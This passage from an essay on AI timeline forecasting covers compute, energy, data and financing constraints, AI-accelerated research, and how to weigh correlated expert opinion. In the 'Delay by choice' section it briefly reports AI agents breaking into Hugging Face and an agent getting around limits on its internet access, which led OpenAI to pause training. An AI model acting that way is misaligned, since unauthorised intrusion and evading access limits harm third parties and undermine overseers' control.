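| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

From level II to level IV of the plan, a faster programme would have cost slightly less in total, mainly because it would have had fewer years of running costs. But Congress had to decide how much to spend each year, and it never spent enough. Dean (2004), who had chaired the plan's task force, writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that a 1980 law called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort. The energy crisis was ending, however, and the government never carried it out. Around 1990 a review panel tried again,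 with a target of 2025 and a budget that would reach $620 million in 1996. Congress cut that year's budget to $244 million.

So nobody ever tested the forecast that there would be a reactor in 1998. Unlike Goertzel, the planners had stated their condition in dollars beforehand, but ERDA listed physics results and engineering results as separate influences on the pace. Level III also assumed "that adequate progress is evident", so a sceptic could have accepted every number in the budget and still doubted the date. Laser fusion, a rival method, did get its money, from the US nuclear weapons programme. Dean wrote in 2004 that the laser then under construction was meant to ignite its fuel around 2010, but it didn't do so until December 2022.

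### How fast the resources are growing

AI companies are getting money on a scale that fusion researchers only planned for. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* puts the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon at $410 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. ERDA's level III fusion programme would cost about $75 billion at today's prices, which these companies now spend in about five weeks.

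Much of this spending doesn't go to the developers of the strongest agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That page and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also give most of the growth rates below, some of them as doubling times, converted here to yearly rates:

| Resource | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train the largest language models | About 5 times, since 2020 |
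| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 times, since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times, since 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times, since mid-2024 |
| Capital spending of the four companies above | 1.8 times, 2025 to 2026 |

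Epoch AI reports that the largest data centre had computing power equal to 80,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. In its September ranking, Epoch AI put the current largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

Training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year for long while the world's computing capacity grows about 2.6-fold, because they would take up an ever larger share of it. If the three developers started from a quarter of the total, they would need all of it after about two years. Either training runs will grow more slowly or chip production will have to speed up.

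### Chips, memory and electricity

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be possible by 2030. It expected electricity to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the 2030 figure is 400 times larger. If the size of the largest run grows fivefold each year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in early 2029. If it grows 2.5-fold each year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, it would reach that size in early 2032. Companies publish little about their newest runs, so either date could be wrong by a year or more.

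Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, concluded that computing, investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing to 2030. It listed shortages of chips or energy, tight regulation and a change of mood among investors as some of the most credible causes of a slowdown.

Chips now look at least as scarce as electricity. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Mint reported in April 2026 that a memory shortage had raised prices sharply, and by May memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Microsoft has cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other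 companies delivered capacity late, Fitzgerald reports.

Improvements in hardware and software partly make up for this. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But in May, Epoch AI found that demand appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

Electricity hasn't stopped the largest projects so far. Developers have gone from empty land to a working data centre in under two years. New power lines and large power stations often take longer, so some developers run gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. But data centres' power capacity can't keep growing at its current rate for ten years. If the power demand of the largest data centre kept doubling every ten months, it would reach nearly 4,000 gigawatts in September 2036, about eight times the average electricity use of the whole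 United States. The rapid growth in resources must therefore end before the deadline in the ten-year claim, possibly well before. Forecasts of general agents in the mid-2030s depend partly on what happens after that growth slows.

### Training data

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032 and put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. One can check this against DeepMind's scaling law. A training run takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, and DeepMind's example used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio,

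*D* = √(20 × 2 × 10²⁹ / 6) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴

or about 800 trillion tokens for the run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030. That is more than twice the estimated stock. Developers can train on the same text several times, add images and video, or have models write new material, so the stock isn't a hard ceiling.

Reinforcement learning has also changed which data developers need most. An agent learning to program needs tasks and a way to check its attempts, and developers can create both. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think that the supply of such material may be easier to expand than that of text, and that AI could help produce it. They found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how close developers are to running short of it. A shortage is probably closer for work that only people can judge.

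### Investors

The largest technology companies paid for the early part of the boom from their own earnings, but that is becoming impossible. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five of them was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that they have issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and that Bank of America estimates capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in the first session after its latest results.

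Published opinions differ on how soon financing will become a constraint. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information described capital as the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips. These companies have to raise a lot of money to buy chips, so they would notice a shortage of capital early. Anthropic is among the companies in the industry that can borrow most easily, so it is a poor guide to whether others can raise enough money.

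Spending can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. If the four companies' capital spending kept growing by a factor of 1.8 each year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of today's US GDP.

Investors' willingness to fund AI also depends on how well it works, which affects how to read the phrase "given adequate resources". Fusion lost its funding largely because people worried less about oil, whereas AI companies will probably keep theirs as long as agents keep improving and lose some of it if progress stops. So if the money arrives, that is a sign that the methods are working. The probability of general agents given adequate spending could therefore be high even if extra spending did little to bring them about.

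### AI's own labour

AI systems might make up for slower growth in other resources by doing some of the research themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Cunningham and colleagues collect several other company figures:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
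- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- In comparisons of research decisions, the same model beat Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50%.
- At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month.

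All these figures come from the companies or rely on their data, and none directly measures how much faster research is going. More lines of code may not mean more discoveries, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

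Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in staff or computing power. In their model, it can if

*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1

Here *r* is the return to research effort, as in the September joint paper on intelligence explosions, and they set it to 1. *u* is the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point a model scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when its training computation or algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. With these values, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

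Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. Between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and staff went from no clear benefit to a claimed fourfold increase in productivity. A 9% gain compounded 16 times is about fourfold. The researchers think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the true gain per point may well be lower. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

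The gap between 9% and 15% overstates the margin. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and AI helped very little at first. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those added 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on *r*, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would lower it to between 13% and 8%. The calculation is a reasonable argument that AI wasn't driving a self-sustaining acceleration over those months as a whole, but it can't rule out that one was starting at the end.

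Even with a strong feedback loop, AI progress might still depend on more hardware. Some improvements to algorithms work only in very large training runs, so researchers might find them faster than developers could build the computers to use them. AI might also get much better at research with measurable results, such as making training cheaper, without improving as much at the broad range of work a general agent must do. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrower kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term.

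In a pilot survey that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran in August 2025, forecasters doubted that growth in "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, would become three times as fast. They were asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting, and 8% among ten superforecasters. If AI proved better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, so both groups would still think the acceleration unlikely.

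The survey of eighteen people is too small to carry much weight, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. It also came more than a year before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. A threefold acceleration is at the top of the range METR considered plausible, but its estimate covers only one company over a much shorter period.

### Delay by choice

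Local opposition can also hold up a project that has all the resources it needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. The $85 billion is about 12% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest this year.

AI companies have also chosen to slow their own work. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

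## How much should expert opinion change an estimate?

The evidence about methods and resources leaves room for a wide range of estimates, so a careful person will still want to know what experts think and how far to move when she hears it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the answer in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(experts say this | it is true) / P(experts say this | it is false)

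The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which Goldman also uses. For example, a ratio of 2 raises an estimate of 30% (odds of 3 to 7) to 46% (odds of 6 to 7).

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 5% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 18% | 43% |
| 1.1 | 5% | 32% | 62% |
| 2 | 10% | 46% | 75% |
| 4 | 17% | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 34% | 81% | 94% |

Anyone who would raise their estimate after hearing a confident expert must also lower it after hearing a doubtful one. Suppose 60% of experts would predict general agents if they were coming and 30% would if they weren't, a likelihood ratio of 2. Then 40% would decline to predict them in the first case and 70% in the second, so hearing an expert decline should lower a 30% estimate to about 20%. Someone who updates on Altman's confidence but ignores LeCun's doubts will end up with a high estimate whatever the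 experts as a group believe.

The starting figure must also come from something other than the opinions being added to it. Most laypeople got their first impression of AI timelines from articles quoting experts. A reader who takes her 30% from a report on a survey and then raises it because of the same survey has counted the survey twice. She could start from time horizons and test scores instead, but experts have seen those too, so their opinions add only what they know or understand beyond the published numbers. A ratio of 2 may be fair for someone who has read nothing about AI but too high for someone who follows it closely.

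### A thousand answers are not a thousand pieces of evidence

AI Impacts' latest survey had 1,580 respondents, but they provide less evidence than 1,580 independent estimates would, because they share some of their error. Averaging their answers removes most of the error particular to each person, since some are too early and others too late, but it doesn't reduce the shared error.

If *n* equally accurate experts each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is

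σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For *m* fully independent experts it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the whole group is equivalent:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that experts whose errors are positively correlated provide only as much information as a smaller number, *m*, of independent experts. With 1,580 experts and a correlation *r* of 0.3, *m* is about 3.3. With ten experts, *m* is already 2.7, and adding more can never raise it above 1/*r*, which is 3.33.

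Suppose a typical researcher's date for human-level machines is off by 20 years (one standard deviation). If the errors were independent, the average of 1,580 dates would be off by about six months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be off by about 11 years, and surveying another 20,000 people would barely reduce that.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on the value chosen. A correlation of 0.1 makes the 1,580 people worth about ten independent experts, and 0.5 makes them worth two. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, an earlier paper on the same problem, also found the combined forecast quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are. The correlation can't be determined from a survey, because the spread of the answers reflects only individual errors, and the shared error can't be seen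 until the event happens. A panel in close agreement may therefore be very accurate, or its members may all be making the same mistake.

There are signs that the shared part of forecasters' errors is large. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the combined date moved by 56 years, so the question must have pushed the answers of at least one of the two randomly chosen groups a long way in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were too low on all four AI tests. But the median forecast there was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, which couldn't have happened if everyone had made identical errors.

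The formula also suggests that which experts one asks can matter more than how many. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a school of thought and 0.1 between schools. A survey of 800 believers in scaling would then provide as much evidence as 2.0 independent experts, while asking one well-informed believer and one well-informed doubter would provide as much as 1.8.

### Do forecasters follow each other?

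Experts can make the same errors without copying each other, for example when they all read the same evidence. Clemen (1987) studied this kind of dependence in *Combining Overlapping Information*. Errors can also spread through deference, when forecasters adopt the dates of a few people they respect. Nobody seems to have measured how common deference is among AI forecasters, so the evidence for it is circumstantial.

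Gopal Sarma and three colleagues reviewed forecasting methods for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They remark that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors". They also show that the field has few original models. One of the most influential is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020, which estimated when developers could afford as much computation as a human brain might use, and put the median date for AGI around 2050. Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research. Others have since put newer figures into these models and got dates around 2030. No independent team has systematically tried to reproduce the models, so a reader who counts each new version as another opinion is mostly counting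 the same assumptions again.

The same people also contributed to the reviews meant to assess the debate. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for comments. Davidson was in the writing group for the other large review of 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers to that report, and Lifland was an informal reviewer. Both reviews relied on METR's time horizons and the Forecasting Research Institute's panels.

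Because of this overlap, the two reviews will be wrong on the same point if METR's tasks turn out to be a poor guide to real work. The overlap doesn't show that anyone deferred to anyone else. Getting comments from both Narayanan and Kokotajlo was sensible, because Narayanan is sceptical of the fast scenarios that Kokotajlo is known for.

Experiments give some reason to worry about copying. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites research in which people who saw each other's predictions came to hold more similar opinions and became less accurate as a group. The paper is mainly about a newer influence that forecasters share, the AI models that many of them now consult privately. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the text of RAND's review, for example. RAND's researchers checked every citation and found no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction,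 though they acknowledge that different models could have the same blind spots.

### Doubting current methods and still expecting agents

About three-quarters of the respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. It is easy to hear this as a prediction that AGI is far off, but the two opinions are separate. Write *S* for "current methods are sufficient" and *B* for "someone builds a general agent within ten years". By the law of total probability,

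P(*B*) = P(*B* | *S*) × P(*S*) + P(*B* | not *S*) × P(not *S*)

Take a researcher who gives current methods a 30% chance of being sufficient. She thinks general agents are 80% likely within ten years if they are, and 30% likely if they aren't, because somebody may find what is missing. Her total is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.24 + 0.21 = 45%

The same researcher might answer "unlikely" on a survey about current methods and "about even" on one about dates. LeCun seems to be an example. In October 2024 he said that reaching human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer.

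Only the 24% supports the claim that the principles are already known. The other 21% covers futures in which general agents arrive by 2036 because of a discovery. In those futures, the people who said the principles were known will have been wrong, though they will probably feel vindicated. If general agents do arrive by 2036, this researcher should raise the probability that current methods were sufficient from 30% to 0.24/0.45, or 53%, which is still far from proof.

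The chance of success if current methods are not enough matters as much to her estimate as the chance that they are enough, though people rarely discuss it. Lowering the chance that current methods are enough from 30% to 10% reduces her total to 35%. Lowering the chance of success if they are not from 30% to 10% reduces it to 31%. Surveys have covered the first number but hardly covered the second. Cybernews poll respondents who expected AGI soon but thought it needed a discovery would presumably put the second number high.

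### Should one shorten researchers' dates?

If forecasters keep erring in one direction, a reader can correct for it. Since about 2021, most forecasters have expected AI to reach given test scores later than it did, often by years. Even a fairly small correction would have a large effect on the ten-year claim. Respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, 18 years ahead. If that wait should be a third shorter, the date becomes 2036.

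In the 1960s, the error was in the opposite direction. Simon expected a wait of twenty years, but 61 have already passed. Tripling today's forecast waiting times to match would give 2078 instead of 2036. So the quality of a correction depends on which past forecasts it is based on.

Simon and Minsky were forecasting the right thing, human-level machines, but they were two famous optimists, and Michie's survey suggests that their colleagues were more cautious. The recent forecasters are much more like the people whose dates one wants to correct, and many more of their predictions have been scored, but they were forecasting test scores. I think most people would agree that recent errors deserve more weight, but they don't justify applying the whole correction to a different target.

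Forecasters have also been correcting themselves, so shortening their dates again could easily overshoot.

If someone can predict which way her estimate will move, she should in principle move it that way now. AI Impacts' date has moved earlier in each of the last three rounds, which is some reason to expect it to do so again, but three moves are weak evidence. If each round were equally likely to move the date either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

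A better correction would apply mainly to work that a computer can check, where forecasters have clearly underestimated the pace of progress. A general agent must also do work that only people can judge, so it won't arrive until AI can do both. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master checkable work by 2030 and the rest by 2040. Moving the first date to 2028 leaves the general agent at 2040, unless the earlier success speeds up research on everything else. People who expect AI to automate AI research think it will, so they draw much stronger conclusions from the same forecasting errors.

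### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that some probabilities about AI are not worth correcting. They were writing about the chance that AI wipes out humanity, not about when anyone will build general agents, but much of their reasoning applies more broadly.

They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count how often similar things have happened, as a car insurer does. She can derive the figure from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. Or she can offer her own judgement and point to her record. Human extinction by AI has no similar cases and no theory, so forecasters have only their judgements, which differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile AI expert put the chance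 of extinction by AI by 2100 at 12%, at least a hundred times the figure of the 25th-percentile superforecaster.

A good track record doesn't help either, because scoring rules can't detect forecasters who exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart reliably with the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, would take about a hundred million forecasts. Pooling forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect published medians to anchor later forecasts. They also make the political argument that a government should give people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that an expert guess of 10% doesn't count as a reason.

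For general agents, the problem with small probabilities mostly disappears. Suppose the true chance is 15% on every question in a set, and one forecaster says 15% while another says 30%. About 60 independent questions, a feasible number, would give the better forecaster a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, which averages the squared errors. The theory is also better, since scaling laws at least connect computation to prediction error. The lack of similar cases remains a serious problem, because no one has ever built a general agent, so the 60 questions would have to be about something else.

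Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They say that forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable and meaningful, and that skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. They object to how the milestones are defined. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it nearly useless for policy, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

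The best reply to the essay came from a reader who asked in the comments how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so uncertain about the risk, yet confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted policies that also do good if it is high. The same question arises with general agents, because a government planning its schools or tax system for the 2030s will act on some view of what AI can do by then, whether or not it writes down a probability. If it does write one down, the public can at least see if it turns out to be wrong.

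They also say that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present researchers' combined answers, and they advised trusting forecasting specialists over AI experts, if one had to trust either. The AI questions from the tournament have since come due, and the AI experts did better on them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* makes a modest case for surveying researchers. It grants that the respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and cites a finding that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how the question was asked. It still counts AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess. In its own survey, the wording of the question changed the estimated chance of human-level machines within ten years about threefold (18% against 6%), which is bad but leaves the estimates usable.

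One can also use expert judgement without asking for probabilities. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) accepts that experts' subjective assessments may be the best evidence available about AI catastrophes and recommends other tools for expressing how unsure the experts are.

### Two ways to report disagreement

The two reviews of 2026 had to tell governments something useful while experts disagreed. Bengio and colleagues wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, some of them nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, and they make no policy recommendations. Their chapter on future capabilities gives four scenarios for 2030, which they developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

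| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, unreliably and with a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Useful assistance with structured work on a computer, but little learning of new skills |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month, with people giving high-level direction |
| Progress accelerates | Anything a human remote worker can do, including learning on the job |

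The last of these describes a general agent by any definition, and "progress continues" comes close to describing one. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and give no probabilities. This is an honest way to report a disagreement nobody can settle, and it probably made it possible to agree on the text. But "plausible" could mean 3% or 60%, and a finance ministry can't divide a budget among four scenarios without some idea of which are more likely.

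The stalled scenario already looks too pessimistic about the length of tasks agents can complete, if not about reliability. The chapter assumes that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time doubles every seven months, reaching several hours by 2027. METR's 80% time horizon reached three hours only two months after the chapter was published, and agents can now finish some week-long tasks.

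Sarma and colleagues sort the evidence by robustness, though they don't give probabilities either. They rate growth in computing, growth in investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and any specific date as low. By robust they mean consistent across sources, not accurate about timing. They also break the disagreement into narrower questions, such as whether scaled-up versions of current systems can handle tasks unlike anything in their training, and say what evidence would settle each one. They name developments that should make planners drop their slower scenarios, such as AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, or automation of more than half of AI research. This is more useful than a list of scenarios because a sceptic can see what to watch for.

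RAND's review seems to rate the movement of forecasts too highly. It calls surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models independent methods, but all three respond to the same new AI models, and the review itself says the markets often move right after a big release. It also treats the narrowing range of forecasts as reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk might converge simply because forecasters start from published figures. AGI dates could be converging for the same reason, and the review doesn't rule that out.

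Sarma and colleagues also explain one large disagreement in two incompatible ways. In the summary, they say that researchers' date for full automation of labour is so late because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Later they attribute the gap to wording. Only the second explanation fits the question, since AI Impacts asked when machines *could* be built to do every job.

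### Possible, likely, or by a given year

People use expert opinion to support at least three conclusions about general agents, and it is much better evidence for some than for others.

The weakest conclusion is that nobody can rule out general agents within a decade, and it needs little support because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to rule them out. Someone who starts at 30% and wants to get below 5% needs evidence about eight times likelier if general agents aren't coming in that time than if they are. Expert opinion could provide this only if it were close to unanimous and came from people with a good record of judging what is impossible. But experts disagree, and those who doubt current methods often still allow that a new discovery could lead to general agents. The doubters may also share the same error. Rutherford was the person best placed to judge atomic energy in 1933,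 and he dismissed it. His colleagues' agreement would have added little evidence, because most of them knew the same experiments he did.

To conclude that general agents are *likely* within ten years, someone starting at 30% needs a combined likelihood ratio above 2.3, and someone starting at 10% needs one above 9. A single good expert could almost be enough for the first person. The second would need roughly three or four independent experts, each with a ratio of 2 and all predicting general agents. A unanimous survey of 1,580 people would provide about that much evidence if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, but the actual survey was far from unanimous. The definition also matters, because researchers give much earlier dates for something close to a general agent than for AI that can do every human task.

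Naming a year is much harder still. Someone who thinks general agents are 60% likely by the end of 2036, with the probability spread evenly over ten years, gives them only an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. To move from "likely by 2036" to "likely by 2029", she needs evidence that would look different if the real date were 2033, and expert testimony would look nearly the same. Researchers three years away from general agents have probably seen similar test results to researchers seven years away and would say similar things about them, so the likelihood ratio between the two dates is close to 1.

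The difference between 2027 and 2030 matters for anything that takes three years to set up. Sarma and colleagues think it has limited practical importance for policymakers, but they also warn that some preparations would come too late on the shortest timelines. However, the forecasts aren't precise enough to reliably distinguish dates three years apart. In November 2026, one report on one company moved Lifland's date by about that much.
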